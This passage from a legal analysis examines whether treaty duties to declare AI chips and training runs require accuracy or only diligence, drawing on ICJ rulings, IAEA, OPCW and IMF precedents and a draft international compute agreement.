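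State A's under-declaration of 2,200 chips is therefore not in itself evidence that it has exceeded a limit on compute. The accusing state would have to prove that separately. A tribunal can also find a breach of a reporting duty and order nothing further. The outcome might be different if other states had suffered a loss by relying on the figure, whereas Argentina could not show a loss from the procedural breaches alone.

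In the *Silala* case of 2022, the Court rejected Chile's claim that Bolivia had breached a duty to notify and consult it about works near the Silala, which flows from Bolivia into Chile. The Court held that customary law requires a state to notify and consult its neighbour only when a planned activity carries a risk of significant transboundary harm, and Chile had not shown any such risk. A court therefore has to establish that a duty to notify applied to the facts before it asks whether the duty is one of conduct or of result. For example, a compute treaty might cover only data centres above a certain size. A state that left a chip in a smaller data centre out of its declaration would then not be in breach under either kind of duty.

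### Why "ensure" can point both ways

Many reporting clauses oblige a state to "ensure" something. In a 2011 advisory opinion on deep seabed mining, the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea interpreted the word as imposing a duty of conduct, which is weaker than the guarantee it suggests in everyday English. Companies may mine the deep seabed only if a state sponsors them, and the sponsoring state has a responsibility to ensure that its company follows the rules. The Chamber held that the state must deploy adequate means and do its utmost to obtain the company's compliance, but need not achieve it in every case.

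The Chamber reasoned that it would be unreasonable to hold a state liable for every violation by a private person under its jurisdiction, and equally unsatisfactory to let the state escape liability because private conduct is not attributable to it. It avoided both results by reading "ensure" as a duty of diligence. The International Court of Justice relied on the Chamber's opinion in 2025 when it classified the duty to pursue domestic climate measures as one of conduct.

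An arbitral tribunal had read "ensure" differently eight years before the Chamber. Ireland wanted the full text of two reports the United Kingdom had commissioned on a nuclear fuel plant at Sellafield, which the United Kingdom had released with passages blacked out. Ireland relied on Article 9 of the OSPAR Convention, a treaty protecting the north-east Atlantic. Under that article, parties "shall ensure that their competent authorities are required to make available" certain information to anyone who makes a reasonable request. The United Kingdom replied that it only had to set up a domestic system for disclosure, that its 1992 regulations had done so, and that its own courts should hear complaints about particular refusals.

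In the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *OSPAR Arbitration (Ireland v. United Kingdom)*, the tribunal held by two to one that the duty required "an outcome of result", which a state could not satisfy merely by setting up a procedure. The majority noted that the drafters had carefully chosen stronger and weaker verbs throughout the convention, and that "shall ensure" was among the mandatory ones. The paragraph on exceptions also referred expressly to national legal systems, while the paragraph setting out the main duty did not, and the majority declined to add a limit that the drafters had left out. Ireland still lost, because the tribunal found that the blacked-out passages were not the kind of information about the maritime area that Article 9 covered.

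The two rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the kind of duty seems to depend more on what a state must ensure than on the word "ensure" itself. The Seabed Disputes Chamber was considering private contractors, whose behaviour a state can influence but not dictate. The OSPAR arbitrators were considering public authorities, whose acts are the state's own, and documents that the British government already had.

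A compute treaty could easily contain a clause that falls between the seabed rule and the OSPAR rule. "Each party shall ensure that operators report their chips correctly" resembles the seabed rule, because operators are private. "Each party shall ensure that its ministry transmits every operator's report" resembles the OSPAR rule. "Each party shall ensure that its register is accurate" is harder to classify. The ministry compiles the register, which favours an obligation of result, but companies supply the figures, which favours an obligation of conduct. A court would have to use the rest of the treaty to decide.

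### From "must submit" to "must be correct"

Suppose State A's treaty contained only the words "Each party shall submit a register of its AI chips." After the 2025 opinion, it would be hard to deny that submission is an obligation of result. If the ministry had filed nothing, its hard work on the draft would be no defence. But it did file a register, which was 2,200 chips short. Whether this is a breach depends on whether the required result is a correct register, on a strict reading, or one the state has prepared with care, on a lenient reading.

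The strict reading starts from ordinary meaning. A register of a country's chips lists the chips it has, so one that omits 2,200 of them is incomplete. The treaty's purpose supports this reading if other governments rely on the figures, since an honest error misleads them as much as a lie. The accusing state can also cite the Court's remark that the content of a document is relevant to compliance, and the OSPAR tribunal's refusal to accept a good system in place of the information itself. It can also point out that State A chose how to count. The ministry could have sent its own staff to the data hall, but it trusted the operator's database and so took a risk that its treaty partners could not control.

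State A can answer by pointing to the verbs the Court used. Paragraph 203 describes the inventory duty as a duty to develop, update, publish and make available, and does not mention a duty to be accurate. The Court did examine the content of pledges, but it judged that content by diligence. Its warning about formality concerned policies that could never achieve their goal, and a register that includes more than 99% of the country's chips is plainly not a mere formality. State A can also invoke the Seabed Disputes Chamber's reason for its reading of "ensure", since private companies hold the facts about chips.

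The comparison with pledges is weaker than it first appears, because a register describes what exists, while a pledge describes what a state intends to do and has no true figure to match. The Court was asking whether a pledge was ambitious enough, which calls for judgment. Diligence may be the only sensible test for that question and still be the wrong test of whether a register is accurate.

Inventories are a closer comparison, but they do not clearly help the accusing state either. Governments mostly calculate their emissions, for example by multiplying the fuel a country burns by a standard factor for that fuel, and nobody can check the total by measuring it directly. Two competent teams can arrive at different totals, and the reference to comparable methodologies suggests that the parties expected inventories to follow an agreed method, not to be perfect. The Court can hardly have meant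 that every inventory later revised by a few per cent had been a breach since publication. An inspector can count chips one by one, however, so the room for error that "result" leaves in an emissions inventory is not a strong reason to leave the same room in a compute register.

The 2025 opinion mentions accuracy directly in paragraph 244. Under the Paris Agreement, parties must account for their pledges in a way that promotes accuracy and completeness, among other qualities, and ensures that double counting is avoided. The Court cited this requirement to show that states cannot put whatever they like in a pledge, but it did not say what follows if the accounts are inaccurate. "Promote" is a weaker verb than "ensure", and the Agreement's drafters used both in the same paragraph. State A could argue from this that drafters who want only an effort towards accuracy say so. The accusing state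 could reply that its own treaty has no such softening verb.

None of these rulings concerned a number that a state had reported in good faith and got wrong. Uruguay had not informed the commission in time, and the United Kingdom had deliberately withheld text. In *Silala* the duty to notify never arose, and in 2025 the Court was not judging any state's figures. A lawyer who cites these rulings as authority that an honest error is or is not a breach is extending them to a situation that was not before the judges.

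If the treaty is mainly for verification, the strict reading seems somewhat better for a clause as bare as this one. The items declared can be counted, the state chooses how to count them, and the ministry's good intentions do not help the other parties verify anything. Harshness is also a weaker objection to this reading because, after *Pulp Mills*, the only remedy for a reporting breach may be a declaration that it occurred. But other parts of the treaty could favour the more lenient reading. A period for corrections, a prescribed counting method or a programme to improve national reporting systems over time would each suggest that the parties expected errors and did not mean to treat every error as a breach.

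The choice between the strict and lenient readings clearly changes the outcome in only one version of the example, where forged records passed a competent audit. In that version, State A is in breach if the clause requires accuracy (the strict reading), but probably not if it requires only care (the lenient reading). Where officials doubted the operator's figure and filed it anyway, State A is in breach under both readings, because the register was neither correct nor carefully prepared. Where the operator's database omitted leased chips, State A is in breach under the strict reading and may well be under the lenient one, depending on whether a diligent ministry would have compared the total with import records.

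### Verbal signals

The wording of a clause gives a first indication of which kind of duty it imposes, but the context and purpose may point to a different one. The entries on adjectives and on qualifying phrases such as "to the best of its knowledge" are based on ordinary meaning, because none of the rulings above interpreted them in a declaration clause.

| Wording | What it suggests | Basis and limits |
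|---|---|---|
| "shall", and sometimes "will" | The duty is binding | Neither word shows whether the duty is one of conduct or of result |
| "publish", "make available", "communicate", "submit" | Result, at least as regards delivery of the document | The 2025 opinion on inventories and pledges; the accuracy of the content remains open |
| "every five years", "before authorisation" | Result as regards timing | The 2025 opinion and *Pulp Mills*; late delivery is a breach even if the content is good |
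| "using comparable methodologies" | Result that includes following the method | The 2025 opinion; a figure may follow the method and still be wrong |
| "accurate register", "complete list" | Result that includes correctness | Ordinary meaning; the treaty still has to fix what counts as accurate |
| "ensure" that private persons do something | Conduct | The 2011 seabed opinion |
| "ensure" that public authorities do something | Result | The OSPAR award, by a majority |
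| "pursue measures, with the aim of" | Conduct | The 2025 opinion on domestic climate measures |
| "cooperate" | Conduct | The 2025 opinion |
| "adopt policies and take measures" | Uncertain | Result in the 2025 opinion, if the measures can achieve the goal; conduct in *Pulp Mills*, for a duty to adopt and enforce regulations |
| "promote accuracy" | Probably conduct as regards accuracy | The Paris Agreement; the Court did not classify these words separately |
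| "to the best of its knowledge", "all reasonable steps" | Conduct | Ordinary meaning; a state that ignores its own doubts gets no protection |

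## How existing treaties word declaration duties, and what happened when declarations were wrong

None of the leading rulings concerned an honest error, but the organisations that receive declarations have had to respond to wrong ones. States declare their nuclear work to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), their chemical weapons and chemical industry to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and their economic statistics to the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The treaties behind these three regimes word the duty to declare quite differently. The governing bodies that respond to wrong declarations are made up of governments or their appointees, so their decisions are political as well as legal and carry less weight than a judgment. The decisions still show how states have treated a fellow member whose declaration was wrong.

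### Nuclear research inside and outside government

A state without nuclear weapons that joins the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty accepts a safeguards agreement, under which it reports its nuclear material to the IAEA. After the IAEA found in 1991 that Iraq had not complied with its agreement, member states negotiated a model Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540) to widen what governments must declare. The IAEA's Board of Governors approved it in May 1997. The protocol extends declarations to some research that uses no nuclear material, such as the development of centrifuges for enriching uranium.

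Under article 2.a, a state "shall provide the Agency with a declaration" that describes and locates such research if the state funds, specifically authorises or controls it, or if somebody carries it out on the state's behalf. Under article 2.b, the state "shall make every reasonable effort to provide" the information for research with no such link, but only if it concerns enrichment, the reprocessing of spent fuel or the processing of certain radioactive wastes. The duty to declare a government laboratory's project is therefore one of result, at least as regards delivery, while the duty for a private laboratory's project with no such link is one of conduct.

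*Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) shows that the negotiators arrived at this division slowly. The IAEA Secretariat's first draft had a single clause for all research, qualified by the words "to the extent known to" the state. In December 1995, Germany pointed out that many bodies in industry and science planned and paid for nuclear research, mostly without needing a licence. It asked which data a state had to supply in every case and which it had to supply only if it had them. Japan added in June 1996 that governments usually could not obtain such information from companies and could not guarantee that it was correct. That October, Germany proposed putting private research under a duty of effort, but the United States and most other speakers opposed this. The committee's chairman included the proposal in the next draft anyway, and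 in January 1997 nobody objected to the division.

Mexico thought the phrase "every reasonable effort" was too imprecise and likely to create loopholes. Britain wanted it understood as a serious obligation, and the chairman kept it on the understanding that it implied a very serious effort. A state that merely forwarded whatever its companies chose to send would struggle to reconcile that with the negotiating record.

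The committee also rejected a much wider exception, Belgium's suggestion that the duty to report be subject to each state's national laws. The Secretariat had replied that a state could then pass laws that neutralised the protocol. Rosenthal and colleagues write that either the protocol would lose much of its force or states would have to regulate a great deal more private activity. The negotiators of a compute treaty would face the same choice, because a government that does not regulate data centres may have no legal power to demand their records.

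Whether the softer clause applies depends on how far the state is involved in the activity. The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) give ownership, funding, administrative control and licensing as examples of state involvement. One sample entry, for an imaginary country, is a privately funded study of laser enrichment at a government laboratory, which falls under the stricter clause, article 2.a. The guidelines are advisory and leave difficult cases to consultation. By the same reasoning, State A's privately run data centre would fall under the softer clause if the government had nothing to do with it. If State A licensed the site, or rented computing time there for its own research, the accusing state could argue that the stricter clause applied.

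The guidelines also allow a state to send corrections or additions at any time. Nothing in them suggests that a correction cancels an earlier breach, and the IAEA did not treat South Korea's corrections that way.

### South Korea's unreported experiments

South Korea's Additional Protocol entered into force in February 2004. On 23 August, with its first declaration under the protocol, the government told the IAEA that scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI), a state-funded body, had enriched uranium with lasers in 2000. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Inspectors arrived a week later, and more unreported work emerged over the next three months.

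The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) gives the quantities. The laser experiments started with 3.5 kg of natural uranium metal and produced about 200 milligrams of uranium with an average enrichment of about 10%. The highest enrichment South Korea reported was 77%. The metal came from a stock of about 154 kg that KAERI had made in the 1980s, also without reporting it. In 1982, scientists at a research reactor in Seoul dissolved a small irradiated fuel assembly to study how to separate plutonium from it. The assembly had contained 2.5 kg of depleted uranium before irradiation. South Korea estimated that the whole assembly held 0.7 grams of plutonium and that the resulting solution held less than 40 milligrams.

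The government said that it had discovered the enrichment only in June 2004, and that the scientists had carried out the experiments without its knowledge or authorisation. About 14 KAERI scientists had taken part in the laser work, with permission only from the institute's president.

The IAEA's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, recorded this plea and then listed four "failures" to report, covering the material used in enrichment, the uranium metal, the plutonium solution and the design of the facilities. None of the four entries allowed for what ministers had known. The duty to report came from South Korea's 1975 safeguards agreement, which, in the text published by the IAEA, applies to nuclear material in all peaceful activities on the country's territory or under its jurisdiction or control. These failures did not arise under Article 2 of the Additional Protocol, which has a softer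 clause for private research. The Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures* attributes the breach to ignorance, since the science ministry could not report an experiment that KAERI had concealed from it.

This case gives State A only limited support. KAERI was a public institute, so the government was pleading that one public body had withheld information from another, which is a weaker excuse than being deceived by a company. The record also shows more than ignorance. South Korea had refused the IAEA's requests to visit the laser centre in December 2002 and April 2003, and it maintained that the laser programme used no nuclear material. Inspectors had found traces of plutonium at the Seoul reactor in 1997 and raised the matter in 1999, but South Korea acknowledged the experiment only in March 2004. In 1983 it had reported the dissolved fuel assembly as an unirradiated one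 that it had discarded. Nuclear accounting's tolerance for measurement error does not cover such an entry.

The Board of Governors discussed the case on 26 November 2004. In the chair's conclusion, which the IAEA (2004) published, the Board called South Korea's failure to report "of serious concern" but did not use the word "non-compliance". Rosenthal and colleagues explain that the Board can report a state's non-compliance to the UN Security Council. The Board had a list of duties that South Korea had failed to perform, so it accepted the substance of a breach but avoided the term that could have escalated the case.

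The IAEA Board said it responded mildly because the quantities were not significant, nothing suggested the experiments had continued, and South Korea had cooperated and taken corrective action. It did not cite the government's ignorance as a reason. If a compute treaty followed this approach, State A's ministry could expect little from arguing that it had not known about the leased chips. It would do better to point out that the missing chips were about half a per cent of the national total and to file a corrected register quickly.

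### A strict inventory with softer edges

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to declare its chemical weapons within 30 days of the Convention's entry into force for that party. Article III requires the "precise location, aggregate quantity and detailed inventory" of the weapons that the state owns or possesses, or that are in any place under its jurisdiction or control. This requirement does not refer to effort or knowledge. The words "jurisdiction or control" also extend the duty beyond the government's own weapons, since a stockpile in a private warehouse on the state's territory is under its jurisdiction even if the government does not know about it.

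The wording is weaker for weapons left over from earlier periods. Under the OPCW's *Article III*, a state must declare whether it has old chemical weapons on its territory, or weapons that another state abandoned there, but it need only provide "all available information" about them. The same phrase applies to a state that abandoned weapons in another country. It seems to demand less than "every reasonable effort", because a state can arguably satisfy it by handing over the documents it has, whereas an effort to provide information may include searching for more.

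The Convention's Verification Annex makes a similar concession for past transfers of chemical weapons between states (OPCW, *A. Declarations*). A state must declare transfers since 1946 that exceeded one tonne per chemical per year. If some details are unavailable for transfers before 1970, it declares whatever information it still has and explains the gaps. The concession is probably there because old files get lost. It cannot rest on the information being in private hands, because these were governments' own shipments.

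Under article VI, which covers industry, a party "shall make annual declarations regarding the relevant chemicals and facilities". The article does not reduce this to a duty of reasonable effort, although private companies own many of the plants and hold the figures. The drafters eased the burden by setting thresholds below which small quantities need not be reported and by asking for less detail. For plants that make ordinary organic chemicals, a government reports approximate output in one of three broad bands, the middle one being 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes.

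If State A's treaty had required it to declare only whether a site held between 20,000 and 30,000 chips, its declaration would have been correct, because both its figure of 24,000 and the inspectors' figure of 26,200 fall within that band.

### Syria's declaration under two governments

Syria joined the Convention in 2013 and declared a stockpile. Foreign ships took the declared chemicals out of the country in 2014, and other states helped to destroy them. The OPCW began to find gaps in the declaration almost at once. Its Declaration Assessment Team identified 26 issues, of which seven had been settled by early 2026. In its January report on Syria, the OPCW (2026) stated that the other 19 involved large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria might not have declared or that inspectors had been unable to verify.

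The OPCW usually said that the declaration could not be considered "accurate and complete", and it was still using that phrase in its February report (OPCW, 2026). This is a test of result. The Secretariat compared the declaration with what its inspectors found and did not have to establish which officials had known about the omissions.

Syria's use of chemical weapons, more than the gaps in its declaration, led to the first sanction. Abdulghany traces the sequence in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*. In April 2020 OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin twice and chlorine once in attacks on the town of Al-Lataminah in March 2017. Syria could hardly have used sarin in 2017 if it had declared and given up its whole programme. The OPCW's Executive Council therefore gave it 90 days to declare the facilities and munitions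 behind the attacks, disclose any remaining weapons and correct its original declaration. Syria did none of this in time. In April 2021 the Conference of the States Parties, in which every member sits, suspended Syria's rights to vote, to stand for the Council and to hold office.

The Conference relied on a rule that allows it to restrict the rights of a member that has failed to carry out measures the OPCW has requested, so the legal ground was the missed deadline of 2020. Abdulghany describes the Council's decision that year as a response to non-compliance, which makes the OPCW less reticent than the IAEA's Board had been. But nobody had to consider whether an honest mistake would have been a breach, because the evidence pointed strongly to concealment.

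That question became more interesting when the Assad government fell in December 2024. The new authorities had not written the 2013 declaration and may well not have known everything it left out. But as Abdulghany explains, Syria remained the same party under international law, with the same obligations. The new government therefore had a duty to correct the declaration.

The OPCW took the change of government into account when it decided on consequences. In *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025), the Council in October contrasted a new opportunity for cooperation with "more than 11 years of obstruction" under the old government. It also acknowledged that the new authorities were cooperating as well as their current abilities allowed. Syria's rights were originally to remain suspended until it had completed every measure on the 2020 list. In November the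 Conference authorised the Council to restore them earlier, "taking into account any progress made". That decision, *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), states that it creates no precedent.

Syria amended its declaration on 15 June 2026, adding facilities, munitions, materials and storage sites. On 9 July, with nineteen issues still open, the Council restored Syria's rights by consensus. DW reported that the Council welcomed the amended declaration and Syria's help with verification, among other steps.

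Work on Syria's old chemical weapons programme has continued since. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports that the OPCW confirmed the destruction of at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014. In October, the state news agency said Syria had handed over about 100,000 documents (Jeles, 2026, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program*). On 24 November, the OPCW's Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, commended Syria's cooperation (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*).

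Syria's efforts therefore helped it a good deal, but only in regaining its rights. They did not lead the OPCW to declare the inventory complete. If an election replaced State A's ministers the week after the register was filed, the new ministers would likewise inherit responsibility for the missing 2,200 chips, though their treaty partners might treat them more leniently. The "no precedent" statement means that State A could not cite Syria's case to demand such leniency.

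### Statistics as accurate "as is practicable"

The IMF's founding treaty is less strict than either of the other two. Under article VIII, section 5 of the *Articles of Agreement* (2020), members undertake to provide economic data "in as detailed and accurate a manner as is practicable" and to avoid mere estimates so far as possible. The IMF must consider members' differing ability to supply the data it requests. Members also need not give so much detail that they disclose the affairs of individuals or corporations. A compute treaty that borrowed this last exception would have trouble covering State A's data centre, because an entry for one operator's site discloses that operator's affairs.

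The IMF's *Strengthening the Effectiveness of Article VIII, Section 5* sets out a January 2004 Executive Board decision that defined breach of the generally worded duty to provide information. Under the decision, providing inaccurate information counts as a failure to provide information. But members owe information only "to the best of" their ability, so a member that could not have provided a more accurate figure has committed no breach. A member that cannot yet produce final data must provide the best provisional data it can. The IMF gives the member the benefit of any doubt about its ability.

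Of the three regimes, this one comes closest to answering the question the courts left open. An inaccurate figure opens an inquiry, and the state has a complete defence if it was unable to provide an accurate one. This test differs slightly from asking whether a ministry took care. A careless ministry would seem to avoid a finding of breach if it could not have obtained a better figure anyway, while a hard-working one might not if it overlooked an available source.

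If a figure looks wrong, the IMF's Managing Director first consults the member on whether it lacked the capacity to do better. If the Managing Director finds no reason to think it did, the member has at least a month to show that it lacked the capacity before a report goes to the Executive Board. The Board then has 90 days to consider the report. It can excuse the member and call on it to strengthen its statistics, or find a breach and set a deadline for remedial action. The Board can issue a declaration of censure, a formal public reprimand, only if the member misses that deadline. After that, the member can lose access to the IMF's general resources, then its voting rights, and finally its membership.

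IMF staff conceded in a 2003 paper that led to the decision that assessing a member's ability would involve some judgment, based on accepted statistical practice and experience. In April 2024, the IMF lengthened the decision's list of required data but did not change its definition of breach.

Under these rules, State A would probably be safe in the forged-records version of the example, since a competent audit had missed the forgery and the ministry could hardly have produced a better figure. It would have more difficulty with the leased chips, because the import records would have revealed the gap and State A would have to explain why it could not have used them. The officials who doubted the operator's figure but filed it anyway would have the weakest case, since they could have obtained a better figure or, if that was impossible before the deadline, submitted the one they had as provisional.

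### Argentina's price and output figures

The best-known use of the procedure concerned Argentina. From 2007 its official consumer price index showed much lower inflation than other evidence did. By 2012 the official rate was about 10% a year, less than half of what most private economists estimated. The IMF also doubted the official figures for gross domestic product.

In 2012 the Executive Board called on Argentina to improve both sets of figures, and it judged the progress insufficient. On 1 February 2013 it issued the first declaration of censure in the IMF's history, for Argentina's breach of its obligation under the Articles. Argentina introduced a new price index and revised its output figures in 2014, but the censure remained in place. A new government took office in December 2015, declared a statistical emergency and rebuilt the price index. The Board lifted the censure on 9 November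 2016.

The IMF openly called this a breach, although its treaty has the most forgiving wording of the three. The rules excuse any member that could not have done better, so a finding of breach implies that the member could have, and the Board can make that finding without accusing anyone of lying. Argentina would have struggled to plead incapacity because it had a long-established statistics agency. The wording protected poor statistical offices, as its drafters intended, but not a capable government whose figures few economists believed.

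The censure hurt Argentina's reputation more than its finances. Unlike the European Union, the IMF cannot fine a member over bad statistics, and Argentina was not borrowing from it at the time.

### Loans drawn on wrong figures

Countries that borrow from the IMF face additional rules. The IMF usually lends in instalments, and before each one the borrower reports whether it has met targets called performance criteria, such as a ceiling on the budget deficit. If the IMF pays an instalment because the borrower reported meeting a target, and the figure later proves wrong, the instalment is "noncomplying" under the IMF's misreporting guidelines. The borrower is then expected to repay it early, unless the Executive Board grants a waiver, for example because the deviation was minor. This applies even if the error was an honest mistake, because the borrower still received money for which it had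 not qualified.

The IMF's 2004 decision treats breach separately from the duty to return money. A wrong report about a performance criterion can breach article VIII only if it made the borrower's performance look better than it was and the IMF acted on it, by paying an instalment, completing a review of the loan or granting a waiver. The general defence of inability still applies. A finance ministry deceived by one of its own agencies might therefore have to return the money without having breached the Articles. If the error was trivial, the Board can find a breach, take no further action and leave the finding unpublished.

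This arrangement separates two consequences that the debate about conduct and result tends to conflate. When the IMF judges whether a state has done wrong, it asks what the state was able to do. When it decides whether the state should lose a benefit that the true figures never entitled it to, only the figures matter. Suppose State A's treaty let it import more chips as long as its declared total stayed below a ceiling, and the extra 2,200 put it above. Its partners could stop the imports because State A had not met the condition, and decide later whether it was at fault.

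### Whether wording follows control

Almost without exception, the Additional Protocol is strict about what a state controls and lenient about what private parties hold, and its negotiating history shows that this was deliberate. The rest of the evidence on whether treaties make this distinction is more mixed.

| What the state declares | Who typically holds the facts | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear research linked to the state | Government bodies and their contractors | Strict: "shall provide" |
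| Other sensitive nuclear research | Private bodies | Soft: "every reasonable effort" |
| Nuclear material under a safeguards agreement | Public and private operators | Strict |
| Chemical weapons under the state's jurisdiction or control | Mostly governments | Strict: "precise location" |
| Old or abandoned chemical weapons | Governments, often in incomplete archives | Soft: "all available information" |
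| Chemical industry | Mostly companies | Strict about declaring, but with thresholds and broad bands |
| Economic statistics | Governments, central banks and companies | Soft: "as is practicable" |

Declaration duties tend to be strict when the state holds the facts and looser when companies do, but there are exceptions in both directions. States owe strict declarations about nuclear material and the chemical industry even where companies hold the facts. The IMF's rule requires only what is practicable, even though it covers the central bank's own balance sheet, which a government can obtain without asking any company.

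A better explanation is that drafters soften the duty where they expect a state to lack either the legal power or the records to find out the facts. Rosenthal and colleagues explain that the older safeguards agreements have no exceptions for domestic law because they mostly required information about nuclear activities that governments already regulated heavily. Many governments had no such control over private research without nuclear material. Lost archives explain the concessions on old weapons and early transfers, and differences in statistical capacity explain the IMF's wording.

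For a compute register, then, how strict the duty should be depends less on whether a data centre is privately owned than on whether the government can require the operator to open its books and let officials count the chips. If State A already licenses large data centres, or the treaty obliges it to, a strict clause would resemble the rules on nuclear material. Without such powers, State A could fairly compare its position with that of the governments that insisted on article 2.b. Neither comparison can override the wording of State A's own treaty. If that wording is strict, the accusing state can add that the negotiators could have used one of several well-known softer formulas and did not.

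In these episodes, refusing to correct a declaration seems to have mattered more to the sanctions than the original error did. South Korea corrected its reports within months and received an expression of concern. Syria and Argentina faced formal sanctions after they failed to take the remedial steps asked of them, and both regained their standing under new governments that cooperated.

Three cases are too few to establish this firmly, and other differences between them may also explain the outcomes. Syria had used nerve agent on its own people, whereas South Korea had produced a fraction of a gram of enriched uranium and had influential allies. Disputes have also arisen over emissions reports under the Kyoto Protocol and data on ozone-depleting substances under the Montreal Protocol. Still, State A's lawyers would be wise to advise the ministry to file the correct figure of 26,200 before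 arguing about whether 24,000 was a breach.

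## Reading a compute declaration clause and fixing what accurate means

A ministry can file a correct figure only if its treaty defines what counts as correct. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues leaves much of this undefined, although its declaration duties are unusually detailed. They wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants states to halt work on superintelligent AI until that work can proceed safely.

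Training an AI model takes a very large number of arithmetic operations, known as floating-point operations or FLOP. The draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires prior approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. To make these limits enforceable, the parties gather their chips into facilities that they declare to a new Coalition Technical Body. The duty to declare applies to every "covered chip cluster", a set of chips with a capacity of more than 16 H100-equivalents. Three servers with eight H100s each in one building are a covered cluster, but two are not. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares the threshold to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory, so a register would have to include many sites much smaller than State A's.

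| Provision | What each party does | Likely kind of duty |
|---|---|---|
| Article IV(2) | "shall report" any training run above 10²² operations before it starts | Result |
| Article IV(2)(a) | includes "an estimate of the total FLOP to be used" | Result as regards supplying an estimate, conduct as regards its accuracy |
| Article V(1) | "ensures" that all covered clusters are in declared facilities | Result, with a strong case for conduct |
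| Article V(2) | makes "reasonable efforts" to monitor the sale and aggregation of chips | Conduct |
| Article V(3) | "locates, inventories, and consolidates" all covered clusters within 120 days | Result |
| Article V(5) | lists serial numbers or other identifiers "where available" | Result, but only for available identifiers |
| Article V(5) | provides "an updated and accurate register" at least every 90 days | Result, including correctness |

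Article V is in the present tense ("Each Party ensures"), whereas an earlier version, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, used "shall" throughout the same article. An accused party could argue that the drafters had turned obligations into statements of intent. This argument is weak because the International Court of Justice has read even "will" as prescriptive, and Article V still provides that the register "must include" certain details. Under the agreement's dispute procedure, as MIRI summarises it, the Executive Council can also respond to a violation by requiring a party to give up hardware. The change of tense affects only whether the duties bind, and does not help to classify them as obligations of conduct or of result.

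### Reporting and estimating training runs

Article IV(2) covers runs by private companies as well as by the state, and a report filed after the run has started is late. This seems to hold even when the government did not know about the run, because a duty limited to known runs would reward a government for not looking. The best argument against this reading relies on a later subparagraph, which requires a party that "discovers" a run above the thresholds to report and halt it. A government could argue that the drafters expected it to miss some private runs, and that its duty to report those runs begins when it finds out about them. But the subparagraph can equally be read as telling a party what to do once it has already failed to report in time.

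The estimate is different because it comes before the run. Even a careful estimate can turn out wrong, so its accuracy is probably a matter of conduct. But the thresholds apply to the run itself. If a company expects to use 0.9 × 10²² operations and uses 1.1 × 10²², it has carried out a run that the state should have reported, however careful the estimate was. A careful estimate may therefore protect the state under subparagraph (a) but leave it in breach of the main duty.

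The parties also need to agree which operations count. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. In an example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an operator declares 10²⁵ operations while its chips perform 1.5 × 10²⁵. The operator can declare the lower figure honestly because it leaves out the repetitions. Article II of the draft defines the measure by the operations "done", which seems to include repetitions, but an explicit rule would be safer. Inspectors could not easily check the count from outside. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that a chip may run at anything from below 1% to around 90% of its theoretical speed, and that there is no simple way to work out its rate of computation from measurements such as power use.

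### Finding the clusters

Article V(1) is the hardest of these provisions to classify. Private companies own most large clusters, and the Seabed Disputes Chamber treated "ensure" as a duty of conduct where a state had to secure the compliance of private contractors. The drafters' notes also support reading Article V(1) as a duty of conduct. Scher and colleagues expect that data centres with 100,000 chips would be easy to find and that those with 10,000 probably would be too. They are unsure about 1,000 and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. It would therefore be odd to read the draft as a guarantee that every state will find every cluster of 17 chips.

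The next paragraph, Article V(2), supports the opposite reading. It requires only "reasonable efforts" to monitor chip sales, so the drafters knew how to ask for an effort when they wanted one. Their notes show that they chose this wording deliberately. They considered having states register every sale but decided against it, partly because they expected few chips to be unaccounted for once the clusters were catalogued. The efforts are meant "to ensure" that new clusters are detected, but those words describe the purpose of the efforts and do not guarantee their success, though one could argue that they oblige a state to achieve a result.

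The two paragraphs conflict if somebody buys loose chips and quietly assembles a new cluster. A state that had monitored sales reasonably would have complied with V(2), but on a strict reading of V(1) it would still be in breach because the cluster was outside a declared facility. The lenient wording of V(2) would then give the state little protection. A tribunal could avoid this by treating V(1) as an obligation of result for clusters that existed when the agreement began, and judging newly assembled ones by V(2). The draft does not expressly make this distinction, but the reference to "newly created" clusters in V(2) gives it some support.

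Article V(3) is easier to classify as an obligation of result, because it combines a deadline of 120 days with the word "all". To locate something ordinarily means to find it, though a state could argue that "locates" describes an activity, which it performed by searching hard. The paragraph's second sentence does depend on a state of mind, because it forbids parties to split up or conceal chips "to evade this requirement". It would not apply if State A's operator moved chips between buildings for ordinary maintenance.

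### Serial numbers and the word "accurate"

Article V(5) requires serial numbers or other identifiers only "where available", but the draft does not specify who must have them available. If no database contains a chip's number but a technician could read it by opening the server, State A would argue that the number was unavailable, and the accusing state would argue that it was available. The accusing state's argument is stronger if State A can send staff into the building. Either way, the qualification covers only identifiers, so it cannot excuse a wrong quantity. Its presence also suggests that the drafters meant the details without that qualification to be right.

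The sentence that requires an "updated and accurate" register every 90 days is the clearest obligation of result in the article. State A's best reply is that a register can be accurate without being complete. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* explains that the IAEA similarly checks a declaration's correctness and completeness separately. Every chip State A listed existed, but the register must include quantities, and State A declared 24,000 chips for the site when the hall held 26,200. The argument would fit better if State A had omitted an entire site and described the others correctly, although State A would then have to answer for the missing site under V(1) and V(3).

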